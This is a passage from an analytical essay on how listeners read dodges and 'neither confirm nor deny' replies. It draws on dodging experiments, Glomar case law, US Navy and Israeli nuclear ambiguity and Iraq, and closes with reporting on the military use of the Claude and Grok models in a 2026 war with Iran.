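A speaker can also avoid a question by talking fluently about something close to it. In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton tested how often listeners notice. They showed 333 people a four-minute clip of a mock political debate. In every version, one speaker gave the same answer about universal health care, but the moderator asked him about health care in some versions and illegal drugs in others. Afterwards, viewers tried to identify which of four questions he had been asked.

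When the answer fitted the question, 85% of viewers correctly picked the moderator's question. When the speaker dodged, only 45% did, and 40% believed that the moderator had asked about health care. The 85% and 45% figures overstate how many viewers remembered the question, since guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

Viewers' goals strongly affected whether they remembered the question. Among those who saw the dodge, 25% of those told to consider whether they liked the speakers could recall the real question, compared with 39% of those given no instructions and 69% of those told to check whether the speakers answered. In a later experiment, Rogers and Norton kept the text of the question on the screen during the answer, and correct recall after a dodge rose from 39% to 88%.

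Listeners did rate a speaker lower for a clumsy dodge. In one experiment, he gave the same answer about health care whether the moderator asked about health care, drugs or the War on Terror. When the question was about the War on Terror, 70% of listeners remembered it, and his average rating for qualities such as honesty and trustworthiness was 2.75 on a six-point scale. His rating was 3.28 after the question about drugs and 3.46 after the question about health care, a difference small enough to be chance. In another experiment, a smooth answer to the wrong question got a better rating (3.24) than a halting answer to the right one (2.78).

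A spokesperson asked whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold can use the same technique by describing the company's cyber safeguards. The topics are close enough that many viewers of a live interview may think they heard an answer. An article that prints the exact question above the reply would make the mismatch easier to notice. Rogers and Norton warn that a loose summary of the question can make it harder to notice, and a caption such as "AI safety" would fit almost anything the spokesperson said.

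### When labels became compulsory

Food labels offer a test with real products. Fat content is easy to measure and print, so if unraveling held, every salad dressing except the fattiest would carry a label voluntarily. Alan Mathios, whose study both Jin and colleagues and Deversi and colleagues cite, found that producers of high-fat dressings did not volunteer the fat content. Many grocery products carried no nutritional information until the law required it.

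The producers' reluctance is consistent with shoppers being as lenient as the receivers in the number game. But it is weaker evidence than the game, because producers may have had other reasons to leave off a label, and their labels only indirectly show what shoppers believe. Jin and colleagues favour compulsory disclosure where the aim is to get everything published and buyers seldom learn of their mistakes. They also caution that a mandate may not achieve what lawmakers want, since companies can comply in ways that people find hard to use. They cite their own work on complex disclosure. As Deversi and colleagues describe it, senders had to reveal their number but could present it as a long sum. Those with low numbers did so, and some receivers misjudged the total.

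### Journalists, investors and intelligence analysts

None of these experiments used an AI company or an armed force as the speaker. Unlike real listeners, participants in the number games knew that the sender had the information, what values it could take and which way the sender wanted to push their guess. Those who saw the right answer after each round learned from it, but a person who misjudges a company's silence about an unreleased model may not find out for months, or ever. Experience elsewhere may not help much either. According to Jin and colleagues, Li and Schipper found that participants had trouble applying what they learned in one disclosure game to another with a different number of possible values.

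Journalists should be better than most at noticing a non-answer, because they asked the question and are listening for the reply. They are like the viewers Rogers and Norton told to watch for dodges, though almost a third of those viewers still missed one. Readers depend on how the journalist reports the exchange. Writing "the company declined to say" makes the refusal visible, which might provoke the distrust that John and colleagues observed. But readers may be more forgiving of a company that keeps a secret than of a date or a job applicant who does. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Business School studies* (2015) discussed the research on personal secrets alongside a second study and concluded that sharing can benefit individuals but hurt businesses.

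Investors are the most likely to learn to read silence correctly. In older experiments by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey, sellers decided whether to disclose an asset's quality, and several buyers bid against each other. Both prices and the quality of undisclosed items unraveled much as the theory predicts. Jin and colleagues caution that the auctions may have introduced biases of their own. Still, investors who trade repeatedly and soon see the results are more like the Harvard group that received feedback. This is less true of investors betting on a model's undisclosed danger level, because the company may reveal it late or never.

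Intelligence analysts have training and strong reasons to get the answer right. The Harvard results suggest that motivation alone is not enough, since receivers did no better when the stakes rose tenfold. Analysts also often face a speaker whose aims are unclear, because a military may want to make a weak system look strong or a strong one look weak. In an experiment that Deversi and colleagues describe, Hagenbach and Perez-Richet found that receivers did worse when senders' incentives to pass for one another were circular like this. A sceptical analyst may know that a foreign military is hiding something but not know whether to raise or lower the estimate of its strength.

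## When does "neither confirm nor deny" hide the answer?

If a military refused to answer no matter what the truth was, its refusal would not change an analyst's estimate. Governments have tried to do this for decades, with mixed results.

The phrase began as an ordinary way to avoid a reporter's question. OGIS's *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from the US government office that mediates disputes over information requests, cites a railroad that used it in 1911 when asked about its plans, and Ford representatives who used it in 1916 when asked about a price cut for the Model T. The phrase entered the law sixty years later because of a ship.

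### The Glomar Explorer

In March 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific. The CIA wanted to raise it without the Soviet Union finding out, so the billionaire Howard Hughes announced that his company would build a ship to collect minerals from the ocean floor. The ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, began lifting the submarine in June 1974. The cover story lasted until early 1975, when newspapers reported the operation after burglars stole Hughes's private files, which included his agreement with the CIA.

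Harriet Ann Phillippi, a journalist, then asked the CIA for records of its attempts to talk the media out of publishing. She used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which obliges US agencies to release records unless one of nine exemptions applies. An agency that withholds a record under an exemption normally admits that the record exists. Here that admission would have revealed the CIA's connection to the ship, because the agency would have had no reason to lobby editors about a ship it wasn't involved with. The CIA therefore replied that whether the records existed was itself classified.

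Judge Wright, in *Harriet Ann Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), compared refusing to confirm or deny that records exist to withholding an imaginary document that read either "Yes, we have records" or "No, we do not". If the contents of that document are secret, an agency can withhold it like any other. The appeals court reversed a judgment in the CIA's favour, although people often describe the ruling as a victory for the agency. The lower court had relied on sealed statements, and Wright required the CIA to explain publicly, in as much detail as it could, why it could not answer. Phillippi had not disputed that such a refusal could sometimes be lawful. By then the government had retreated from its refusal to discuss any involvement with the ship, because of papers it had disclosed in a tax case in Los Angeles. The same court held in 1981 that the CIA did not have to release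 documents about its efforts to suppress the story, according to the Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1981).

The secrecy left uncertainty even after the leak. Bennett (2024), writing for an association of former intelligence officers, recalls that some news outlets reported that a few items had been recovered, while others reported that the whole submarine had. A court in a 1981 information case wondered whether the ship had some third purpose that was still secret.

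The CIA has argued that either confirming or denying that it has records can reveal sensitive information. In a later case, the historical researcher Paul Wolf sought CIA records on Jorge Eliécer Gaitán, a Colombian politician assassinated in 1948. A CIA official argued that confirming the agency had records on a foreign national could expose a source or a target of surveillance. The official said either answer would also help a foreign intelligence service work out where the CIA was looking and concentrate its own limited security resources there. In a case about Syria, another CIA official said that denying the agency had records might reveal that it was unable to carry out an operation.

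### When officials have already said it

An agency that has officially acknowledged a fact loses the right to refuse to confirm it, as the D.C. Circuit (2013), the federal appeals court that decides many of these disputes, explained in *ACLU v. CIA*. The difficulty lies in what counts as an official acknowledgement. Judge Henderson (2007), in *Paul Wolf v. Central Intelligence Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation*, applied a test with three requirements:

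- The information requested must be as specific as the information already released.
- It must match that information.
- It must have become public through an official and documented disclosure.

Wolf had an unusually good example in fifty-year-old testimony by the CIA's director. After Gaitán's murder set off riots in Bogotá, Congress asked why the agency had not predicted them, and the director testified that it had. According to the Department of Justice's summary, the court ruled in Wolf's favour on this point because the director had quoted from agency dispatches in his testimony. The CIA had to acknowledge the records he had disclosed, but it could still refuse to say whether it had any others.

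The courts are especially strict about who disclosed the information. Judge Garcia (2024), in *James G. Connell, III v. Central Intelligence Agency*, lists bodies that cannot acknowledge something on the CIA's behalf, including the FBI, the State Department and Congress. In one earlier case, the government's personnel office had told a man that the CIA held his employment records, and the courts still allowed the CIA to neither confirm nor deny that it had them. Only the agency or someone with authority over it, such as the president, can end the secrecy. The courts reason that a statement from outside the agency could be mistaken, whereas confirmation by the agency would remove "any lingering doubts".

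This rule has produced odd results. Valerie Plame Wilson, a former CIA officer, had a letter on agency letterhead from the CIA's personnel department that gave her dates of service. A member of Congress published the letter in the Congressional Record. In 2009 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, agreed that the letter was reliable evidence but held that the CIA had not officially acknowledged the dates.

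The American Civil Liberties Union had more success when it asked the CIA for records about drone strikes. The CIA refused to confirm or deny having any, saying it had to keep secret whether it was involved or even interested in such strikes. But the president, his counterterrorism adviser and the director of the CIA had all spoken publicly about American drone strikes, though none had explicitly said that the CIA held records on the subject. The D.C. Circuit concluded in 2013 that nobody could believe that an intelligence agency had no "intelligence interest" in strikes its own government was carrying out. As Garcia reads the decision, the agency lost because the officials' statements had invalidated its stated reason for refusing.

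The New York Times relied on that ruling when it asked about a programme to arm and train Syrian rebels. In July 2017 the Washington Post reported that President Trump had ended such a covert CIA programme. Trump wrote on Twitter that the Post had "fabricated the facts on my ending massive, dangerous, and wasteful payments" to the rebels. He discussed the story with the Wall Street Journal the next day, and a general at a conference answered a question about the programme's closure. The CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had any records, and in 2020 the Second Circuit upheld the refusal by two votes to one.

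In *The New York Times, Matthew Rosenberg v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2020), Judge Walker wrote for the majority that Trump might only have been repeating something he thought the Post had made up. Neither the tweet nor the interview mentioned the CIA, so its part in any programme remained in doubt. Walker also found that the CIA had given broader reasons for secrecy than in the drone case, because it wanted to protect its methods and activities as well as the fact of its interest.

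Chief Judge Katzmann pointed out in dissent that the Post had never called the payments massive or dangerous. Those were Trump's words, and payments must exist to be massive or dangerous. Katzmann thought the majority had confused two kinds of doubt. In Wilson's case, the doubt was whether an unofficial source had its facts right, but a president describing his own decision is an official source. He also noted that the Times was asking for little at this stage, since a "yes" would have shown only that the CIA had records about the payments, not that it had made them.

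Katzmann has the better argument about what an ordinary reader would have understood from the tweet. But the majority was applying a legal test that requires much more than that, and a refusal can pass it even when hardly anyone is still in doubt. A perfectly neutral refusal from the CIA would add nothing to what readers knew, but it wouldn't undo what they had learned elsewhere, so a reader who was 95% sure of the programme after Trump's tweet would still be 95% sure. In the Syrian case, the refusal could still protect mostly the details of who ran the programme, how, and with whose help.

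### Warships and New Zealand

The US Navy has the clearest blanket policy. Since the 1950s it has refused to say whether any particular ship is carrying nuclear weapons. It gives the same reply whether or not the ship has them, so an enemy must treat every ship that could carry them as possibly armed, and a thief or saboteur cannot tell which ones are.

A "neither confirm nor deny" policy can still work when much of the general picture is public. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines. The Navy afterwards said that it did not, as a general policy, deploy nuclear weapons on such vessels, but it still refused to discuss individual ships. The general statement lowered everyone's estimate of the chance that any one of these vessels carried nuclear weapons, and the refusals did not change that new estimate.

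New Zealand showed that a listener can refuse to accept the uncertainty. David Lange's Labour Party won office there in 1984 after promising to keep nuclear weapons out of the country. Early in 1985 the United States asked to send the USS Buchanan, an ageing, conventionally powered destroyer. The ship could carry nuclear depth charges, though many people thought it probably had none on board. The United States would not say whether it did, and New Zealand refused the visit. The United States cut back military cooperation and in 1986 suspended its security obligations to New Zealand under their alliance.

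New Zealand's ministers could have turned the Buchanan away without reading the refusal as a "yes". Suppose they thought there was a 5% chance that the ship carried nuclear weapons, and would accept it only if the chance was below 1%. A neutral refusal would leave the figure at 5%, so they would turn the ship away. The Navy had kept its secret, but it also needed the ministers to give it the benefit of the doubt, which a policy of refusing to answer cannot guarantee.

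The Americans could have solved the immediate problem by saying that the Buchanan carried no nuclear weapons, if that was true. Every host government would then have expected the same assurance about the next ship, and would have taken its absence to mean that the ship was carrying them. The Navy gave up a port visit, and eventually a working alliance, partly so that its refusals to answer about other ships would not give anything away. A blanket policy requires the same refusal even when there is nothing to hide, as may have been the case with the Buchanan.

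New Zealand later found a way to admit foreign warships without being told whether they carried nuclear weapons. Under a 1987 law, the prime minister can admit a warship if satisfied that it carries no nuclear explosives, and can rely on New Zealand's own information to decide. The American destroyer USS Sampson visited on these terms in 2016.

### The objection from accountability

If an agency gives the same "neither confirm nor deny" reply whether or not it did something, the reply also hides whether it did something wrong. People who suspect that a government has spied on them or deceived them may need the answer before they can begin a complaint.

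British law allows such replies much as American law does. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 requires public bodies to say whether they hold requested information, unless confirming or denying it would harm national security or another protected interest. The police and intelligence services also neither confirm nor deny in court. When several women sued London's Metropolitan Police over long relationships with men who turned out to be undercover officers, the force at first would neither confirm nor deny that the men had worked for it, so the women had to challenge that reply before they could argue about how the officers had treated them. In 2014 the High Court ruled that the force could not keep giving that reply about two of the officers, whose role was by then public knowledge. In another case that year, the Court of Appeal said that "neither confirm nor deny" is not a legal principle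 and that a government needs to justify using it.

The usual defence is that someone other than the public can have the full answer. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints about the intelligence services. It can hear argument in public on whether a practice would be lawful if it existed, then examine the real facts in private. American judges can read secret statements from the agency. This answers part of the objection, but Wright was wary of it because a judge who reads such a statement alone gets no help from the one party with a reason to challenge it. The court therefore wanted a public explanation first.

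It is hard to find out how often American agencies "neither confirm nor deny" that records exist. For *We FOIA'd every federal agency for their 'Glomar' responses*, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which gives journalists legal help, asked every federal agency for its refusals of this kind from fiscal years 2017 to 2021. Nearly 300 agencies or parts of agencies provided data, and together they had issued more than 5,000 such refusals. The FBI denied the request, and the CIA had not given a final response by March 2024. Outside the National Security Agency (NSA), most of the refusals cited personal privacy or law enforcement. Some of these are easy to defend. The existence of a police file can damage a person's reputation, and an agency can keep it secret only by giving the same reply about everyone, including people who have no file.

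A requester who wins a case against such a refusal may not get much, either. The National Security Archive, a research group that campaigns for declassification, says agencies that lose often admit the documents exist and then withhold them as classified. The requester learns only that the documents exist, though sometimes that is the fact that matters, as it would have been for anyone trying to establish that the CIA had a connection with the Glomar Explorer.

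### Refusing when there is nothing to hide

"Neither confirm nor deny" hides the answer only if the speaker also says it when the honest answer would be harmless. *Consistent Glomarization*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives an example of a speaker who doesn't do this. A lawyer questions a witness about an affair. The witness refuses to say whether the couple slept together in New York or Chicago, but answers "No" when asked about Miami, which suggests that they did in the other two cities.

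After the first two questions, the jury could still think that the witness never discusses such things. The denial about Miami rules that out, which changes the meaning of the two earlier refusals and any later ones.

Even large institutions can undo a "neither confirm nor deny" answer by confirming the fact elsewhere. The National Security Archive describes two letters that the National Security Agency sent to a reporter, Jason Leopold, in early 2014. In one, the agency would neither confirm nor deny the existence of DISHFIRE, a project for collecting text messages. In the other, it confirmed that DISHFIRE existed while telling him that it would not speed up his request.

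Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, argues in *Meta-Honesty* (2018) that a person in ordinary life can't be completely consistent about refusing to confirm or deny, a practice he calls Glomarization. He imagines that he spent last night hiding a fugitive marijuana seller from the federal authorities. When a friend asks what he did, he avoids lying by saying that he can neither confirm nor deny what he was doing. For this to reveal nothing, he would have to give the same reply after every quiet evening at home. He would also have to give it to every other question to which some possible version of him would have a guilty answer, and there are so many of these that he could never answer anything. Yudkowsky adds that federal agents at the door won't know about his long-standing habit or be impressed by it.

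*Glomarization FAQ* (2023) describes how its anonymous writer tries to follow such a policy. The rule is to refuse any question if one of its possible answers would be worth concealing, whether or not that answer is true. The writer admits to breaking it constantly, since "I stole your car" is a possible answer to "What did you do today?", and suggests weighing harms and benefits instead. By that test, it makes sense to refuse a police question because a guilty answer would hurt more than an innocent one would help. It also makes sense for a lottery winner to give their address if the lottery excludes Canadians and needs the address before paying out a million dollars, even if the winner would slightly prefer to keep it private.

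The writer also proposes refusing at random, so that someone who robs banks on 1% of days would refuse to discuss only 2% of days, or 10% to be safer, rather than every day. But if the robber refuses on 2% of days and those include all the robberies, half of the refusals conceal a robbery, so a refusal raises a listener's belief that there was a robbery that day from 1% to 50%. If the robber refuses on 10% of days, a refusal raises it to 10%. It stays at 1% only if the robber refuses every day. Random refusals can therefore give a speaker deniability, because a 50% chance of guilt is not proof, but they don't come close to hiding the secret from someone who only needs a reason to investigate.

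*Privacy, Honesty, Imperfect Glomarizing* presents a trilemma in which a person who never deceives can keep secrets only by refusing to answer so consistently that the refusals reveal nothing. Nobody who holds normal conversations does this perfectly, so everyone gives up a little honesty or a little privacy.

### Naming the questions in advance

Yudkowsky's argument is about a policy that covers everything a person might want to hide. He accepts that consistent refusal works for a narrow subject, and gives the example of whether a submarine is carrying nuclear weapons. Anyone can recognise that question, most listeners understand why the reply is always the same, and a captain can refuse to answer it every time and still hold a conversation. None of this is true of ordinary questions like "What did you do last night?", which the broader policy would also have to cover.

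Some agencies already give this answer routinely. According to OGIS, the CIA's website lists ten subjects on which it will neither confirm nor deny having records, including covert relationships and the names and salaries of its staff. The NSA issued more than 400 such refusals in each of the five years the Reporters Committee studied. Someone who receives one of them has much less reason for suspicion than someone who receives an agency's only refusal that year, although the count doesn't show how many of the refusals concealed anything.

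The objection therefore fails against a policy of refusing a fixed list of questions, but three difficulties remain. The first is deciding which questions belong on the list. A developer might refuse to say whether any unreleased model has crossed its top cyber threshold, but still answer when a reporter asks whether safety concerns have delayed a launch or whether staff have lost access to a model. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, so truthful answers to those questions could reveal what the developer had refused to say. The list has to include these related questions too, and it grows as listeners think of more of them.

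Agencies have partly dealt with this by using a rule for when to refuse that does not depend on the answer. The lawyer in the *Connell* case had asked about the CIA's "operational control" over detainees at Guantánamo Bay. The CIA searched the records it had already released or reviewed for release, handed over two documents with some passages removed, and withheld a third. It then refused to say whether it had any records that would show a classified connection. The CIA searches its open files and refuses to discuss its secret ones whatever the secret ones contain, so the lawyer could not tell from the split reply whether there was anything more to find.

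A sudden switch from denials to refusals is also suspicious. The *Glomarization FAQ* was published partly to create a dated record that the policy existed before whatever question came next. An AI company that announced a blanket refusal while testing an unusually capable model would face the same suspicion. It could reduce that suspicion only by keeping the policy through many models, including some that everyone later learned were harmless.

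The hardest part may be sticking to the policy when an honest "no" would help. A few months after publishing the FAQ, its author added a note admitting to having told the truth in the heat of the moment, and concluded that following through matters more than devising clever rules. The Navy did follow through with the Buchanan, and lost a port and an ally as a result. A developer would face the same problem if a false report that its new model could attack power grids was frightening customers and regulators, and the company had tests showing otherwise. Staying silent would leave people worrying about a danger that did not exist, but if the company denied the report, its earlier and later refusals to comment would no longer hide the answer.

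## How are ambiguous government and military statements read?

Unlike that developer, a government sometimes wants people to keep worrying. An enemy who suspects that a country has a powerful weapon may decide not to attack, even if the weapon does not exist. Ambiguity can also spare other governments from having to respond. If a country announces a new weapon, its neighbours may have to match the weapon or punish the country, but they can ignore a rumour. Armed forces also keep quiet about how a weapon works because an adversary who knows may find a way to defeat it. Mahnken adds in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can reveal a little to make a rival spend money defending against something it only half understands.

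### When revealing a secret capability pays

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses clandestine capabilities, which, unlike most weapons, may stop working once the enemy learns about them. In the 1960s the United States was good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but its leaders kept this secret because the Soviets could respond by making their submarines quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the Americans needed years to recover some of the tracking ability they had lost.

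A military capability can't deter an adversary that doesn't know about it. Green and Long compare this to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine to deter an attack but doesn't tell anyone in time. A state could claim to have such a capability, but its adversary may suspect a bluff. A demonstration is more convincing, but it may also show the adversary which weaknesses to fix.

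Green and Long (2019), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, concluded that states in a long peacetime rivalry are more likely to reveal a secret capability if it can potentially be duplicated and the adversary may be unable to counter it. Their earlier essay gives an example from each extreme. According to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s, CANOPY WING, for interfering with Soviet command systems, including those that controlled nuclear forces. The Americans had strong reason to hide it because the Soviets could have repaired the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. But in 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. This interception method was useful but far from unique, and the Soviets would have found it slow and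 expensive to change their procedures.

A state can also reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that stealth was real while feeding them misleading details about it. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had found a countermeasure. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends this approach more generally. For example, a navy could show that it can hit ships at a certain range but keep the missile's technical data secret. Holmes warns that appearances easily impress observers. Soviet warships, which carried their missiles and guns on deck, looked more formidable than American ships, which stored missiles inside the hull and were better. A revealed capability may also spread to others, a risk that Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debated with Green and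 Long in *Correspondence*.

For AI, the two conditions apply differently to a particular exploit and to the model that wrote it. An agency that wants to use an exploit has to hide it, because the target can patch the flaw. The target has no similar fix for a foreign government having a model that is good at finding flaws. Others will have comparable models before long, since the best open-source systems are less than a year behind the frontier, according to the news outlet Semafor. By Green and Long's reasoning, a government could often admit that it uses such a model without losing much. A government that still refuses may have diplomatic or legal reasons, or it may just refuse all such questions.

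### Israel

Since the mid-1960s, Israel has neither confirmed nor denied having nuclear weapons, while stating that it "will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East". In *Israel's Nuclear Opacity/Exemption*, written evidence to the British House of Lords, Cohen points out that Israel has never explicitly defined "introduce". In 1968 its ambassador in Washington, Yitzhak Rabin, privately suggested that the word meant declaring or testing a weapon. On that reading, a country could truthfully make the pledge while holding undeclared, untested weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an official of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission later repeated the pledge to the newspaper Haaretz and said that Israel "neither adds to nor subtracts from this statement".

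Outside experts nevertheless treat Israel's possession of nuclear weapons as settled. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists Israel among the world's nine nuclear-armed states while noting that it does not publicly acknowledge its weapons. SIPRI's table of world nuclear forces (SIPRI, 2026) puts the arsenal at about 90 warheads. Cohen reports expert estimates ranging from under 100 to 300.

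The refusal itself did little to produce this belief. By Cohen's account, American officials quietly briefed Congress around 1970, and the New York Times soon learned that Israel had a working nuclear capability. A consensus formed in the late 1980s, after Mordechai Vanunu, who had worked at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, told the Sunday Times what he had seen. Some of the other evidence is disputed. According to Cohen, a flash that an American satellite detected over the South Atlantic in 1979 was apparently an Israeli test, but SIPRI finds no conclusive public evidence that Israel has tested a weapon.

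Israel's nuclear weapons are hardly a secret, so the main effect of its policy of ambiguity is to let other governments avoid reacting to them. Even a foreign minister who is privately certain that the weapons exist has no official statement to respond to. Cohen traces the policy to a secret understanding in 1969 between Prime Minister Golda Meir and President Nixon, of which no written record is available. Under that understanding, Israel would keep to its formula, and the United States would end its annual visits to Dimona, stop pressing Israel to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and provide diplomatic cover. Defenders of the policy argue that Arab governments also prefer it, because an open declaration would lead their own publics to demand that they challenge Israel. New Zealand's ministers refused to accept similar ambiguity about American warships, but most governments have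 accepted it from Israel.

Cohen wants the arrangement to end. He argues that it damages Western governments' credibility on nuclear weapons, keeps Israel out of arms control talks and prevents Israelis from debating the subject openly. His objections are mostly about accountability, and they apply even though the policy now misleads few people.

States that admit having nuclear weapons can still be ambiguous about how many. According to SIPRI, Britain announced in 2021 that it would raise its limit on warheads and stopped publishing the size of its arsenal. In March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in France's arsenal and said that the government would no longer disclose its size. Outsiders therefore know that both governments intend increases, but no longer have official figures to check.

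### Iraq

Before the 2003 invasion, many governments read Iraq's behaviour as a sign that it was hiding chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Iraq had explicitly denied having any, most fully in a declaration of about 12,000 pages in December 2002. But it had spent years lying to United Nations inspectors and obstructing them, and it could not document everything it said it had destroyed.

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons under Charles Duelfer. Its final report, usually called the Duelfer report, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The report also said that Saddam Hussein wanted the United Nations to lift its sanctions, which required him to show that the weapons were gone. But he also wanted Iran to think that he might still have them, and any proof he gave the United Nations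 would also inform Iran.

Scholars disagree about how deliberate the ambiguity was. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who has studied Iraqi records, argues that the regime's problem was instead that being fully honest about its weapons would have exposed its earlier lies. On either account, a disarmed Iraq had reasons to behave suspiciously.

An analyst who underestimates how often a disarmed state would obstruct inspectors will read too much into obstruction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst sees a 50% chance that Iraq has hidden weapons, and expects it to obstruct inspectors 90% of the time if it does and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Obstruction then raises the analyst's estimate to 90%. If a disarmed Iraq would actually obstruct inspectors 70% of the time, the estimate should rise only to 56%.

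A listener who took every ambiguous answer about weapons of mass destruction as a "yes" would have been right about Israel and wrong about Iraq. The belief that Israel had them rested on a witness from inside the programme and decades of other evidence. Listeners knew that Iraq had once had them, and much of the newer intelligence was mistaken. Iraq's suspicious behaviour seemed to confirm that intelligence, although Iraq was almost as likely to behave that way if the weapons were gone.

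### Which AI did the United States use against Iran?

The American war against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026, and in its first days officials gave two different replies to questions about AI. At a briefing, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth mentioned autonomous systems and drones with "smart AI aspects to them", and added, "a lot of which I can't talk about here". CNA's *US military's reported use of Claude raises questions about AI in warfare* reported that he would not say whether the military was using AI in Iran.

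Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, which ran the operation, gave more detail. He told Bloomberg that "Centcom uses a variety of AI tools" (Manson 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). He said the tools screened incoming data and generated "points of interest" for analysts but did not make targeting decisions. He declined to name the tools or the companies behind them.

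People familiar with the operation told Manson anonymously that Central Command was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from more than 150 sources. They said that Anthropic's Claude was one of several language models installed on Maven and had become central to the operation. The Washington Post had already reported that the military was using both Maven and Claude. Anthropic declined to comment, and Palantir did not immediately respond.

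Nobody could tell from the refusals whether the military had used Claude, since Hawkins declined to name any tool and would presumably have given the same reply either way. The evidence for Claude's use came from anonymous sources and the known fact that the Pentagon had integrated it into its classified networks in 2024. CNA therefore described the use as "reported" in its headline, and added in the article that outsiders did not know exactly how the military was using the model.

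Anthropic's silence is not much better as evidence. Trae Stephens, co-founder of the weapons company Anduril, confirmed that its technology was in use in the conflict, so some suppliers could evidently disclose this. But Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Hegseth had responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. The two sides had just resumed talks, and confirming or denying Claude's use in the conflict could have disrupted them. A supplier's contract may also restrict what it can say.

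The official replies could also be read the opposite way. *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, from the Iranian agency Mehr News, quotes a US senator as saying there was "no reason to believe" that AI had been involved in targeting at all, though she wanted to know for certain. Hawkins's account makes this hard to accept unless "targeting" means only the final decision, because he describes AI finding places for analysts to consider.

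More came out in September, when Bloomberg published an investigation into an American strike that killed more than 150 people, mostly children, at a primary school in Minab on the first day of the war. NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'* summarises the findings. The school stood on land that an Iranian naval unit had once occupied, and American records still classified it as a military site. Someone entered it into Maven with other potential targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven's AI. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, said he believed a human had made the decision with AI's help. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

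This supports Hawkins's claim that people made the final decisions, but casts doubt on his assurance that AI was only one tool in a rigorous process. It does not show that Claude proposed the school, because Maven contains several models and other software.

A later report makes it easy to draw that conclusion. The testing company Vals gave AI models satellite photographs of the school and asked them to identify military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of the trials in which Vals told it the images were real. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) mentioned the strike in the same headline. But the article explains that the tests could not establish whether any model had contributed to the strike, and Anthropic had not yet released Opus 5.5 when the strike took place.

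### The sworn statement about Grok

In June, a Pentagon official named an AI model in a lawsuit about air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over the gas turbines that power its Colossus 2 data centre. Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026) reports that the Justice Department asked a federal court in Mississippi on 15 June to dismiss the case, supporting its request with a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

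Stanley wrote that Grok, xAI's model, "is deployed in Maven Smart Systems (MSS)" for missions including targeting, intelligence and recruitment. In the sentence that attracted the most attention, he wrote that "MSS frontier workflows enabled US forces to deploy over 2,000 munitions" against as many targets within 96 hours (Gungor, 2026, reporting for Turkey's Anadolu Agency). He called this a testament to the "operational efficiency made possible by the Grok Gov Model", the version of Grok for government use. Terrill (2026) noted in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* that Stanley did not explain how operators used the model in combat.

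The subject of that sentence is a set of Maven workflows, and Grok is credited with making them more efficient. Press accounts gave Grok a progressively larger role. Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* kept Maven as the subject in its text, but its headline mentioned Grok and not Maven. Terrill wrote that US forces had used Grok to "help deploy" the munitions. In an account carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Grok itself had "enabled" US forces to deploy them. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* said the administration had relied on Grok "to direct thousands of missile strikes". The headlines of Dunya News' *Pentagon used Elon Musk's Grok AI to fire missiles at Iran* (2026) and Sunil's *Pentagon officials say Grok was used to fire 2,000 missiles at Iran* (2026) went further, describing Grok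 as used to fire the missiles.

The table separates what Stanley swore to from what readers could only infer.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Grok runs inside Maven, and its uses there include targeting | Stanley's sworn statement |
| Maven workflows helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours | Stanley's sworn statement |
| Grok made the operation more efficient | Stanley's sworn opinion, without details |
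| Grok suggested some of the 2,000 targets | Inference from its use for targeting |
| Grok launched or guided weapons | None in the quoted passages, and Hawkins had said that AI tools did not even make targeting decisions |

The headlines also turned "munitions" into "missiles", although the United States was dropping bombs and launching drones as well.

The dates also make Grok's role unclear. Terrill places the 96 hours in the first four days of the war. Manson's sources described Claude as central to operations at about the same time, and Arab News reports that Claude initially powered the military's targeting programme. Stanley's statement that Grok "is deployed" in Maven describes the situation in June. It doesn't show that Grok was already there on 28 February, or how the work was divided if both models were. His sentence about efficiency strongly suggests that Grok played some part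 in those four days, but doesn't say so outright.

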